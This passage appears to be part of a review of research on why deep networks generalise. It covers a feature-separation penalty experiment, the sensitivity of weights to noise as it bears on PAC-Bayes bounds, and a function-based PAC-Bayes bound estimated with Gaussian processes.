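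To test their explanation, Göring and colleagues trained six-layer networks on photographed house numbers, adding a penalty that pushes the features of images in the same class apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour error rose. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty may have changed other things, and the nearest-neighbour error is itself an error on held-out data. Their decomposition also makes the bound somewhat looser, because the extra network's error on the left-out part, which could be measured directly, never exceeds the sum of the first two quantities.

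Their experiments suggest why guarantees based on noisy weights are hard to tighten. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour rule on the same noisy features still reached 84%. The final linear layer was more sensitive to noise than the features, and this sensitivity loosens a PAC-Bayes bound.

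Zhang and Louis favour a PAC-Bayes bound based on functions instead of weights. Its complexity term depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, which is higher when the labels follow a pattern that the architecture readily produces. In their experiments with two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was non-vacuous, rose with label noise and ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty. But it applies to a randomly drawn function that fits the data, not to the trained network. They also estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates the network as infinitely wide, so the bound cannot reflect the optimiser or the features that a real network learns.
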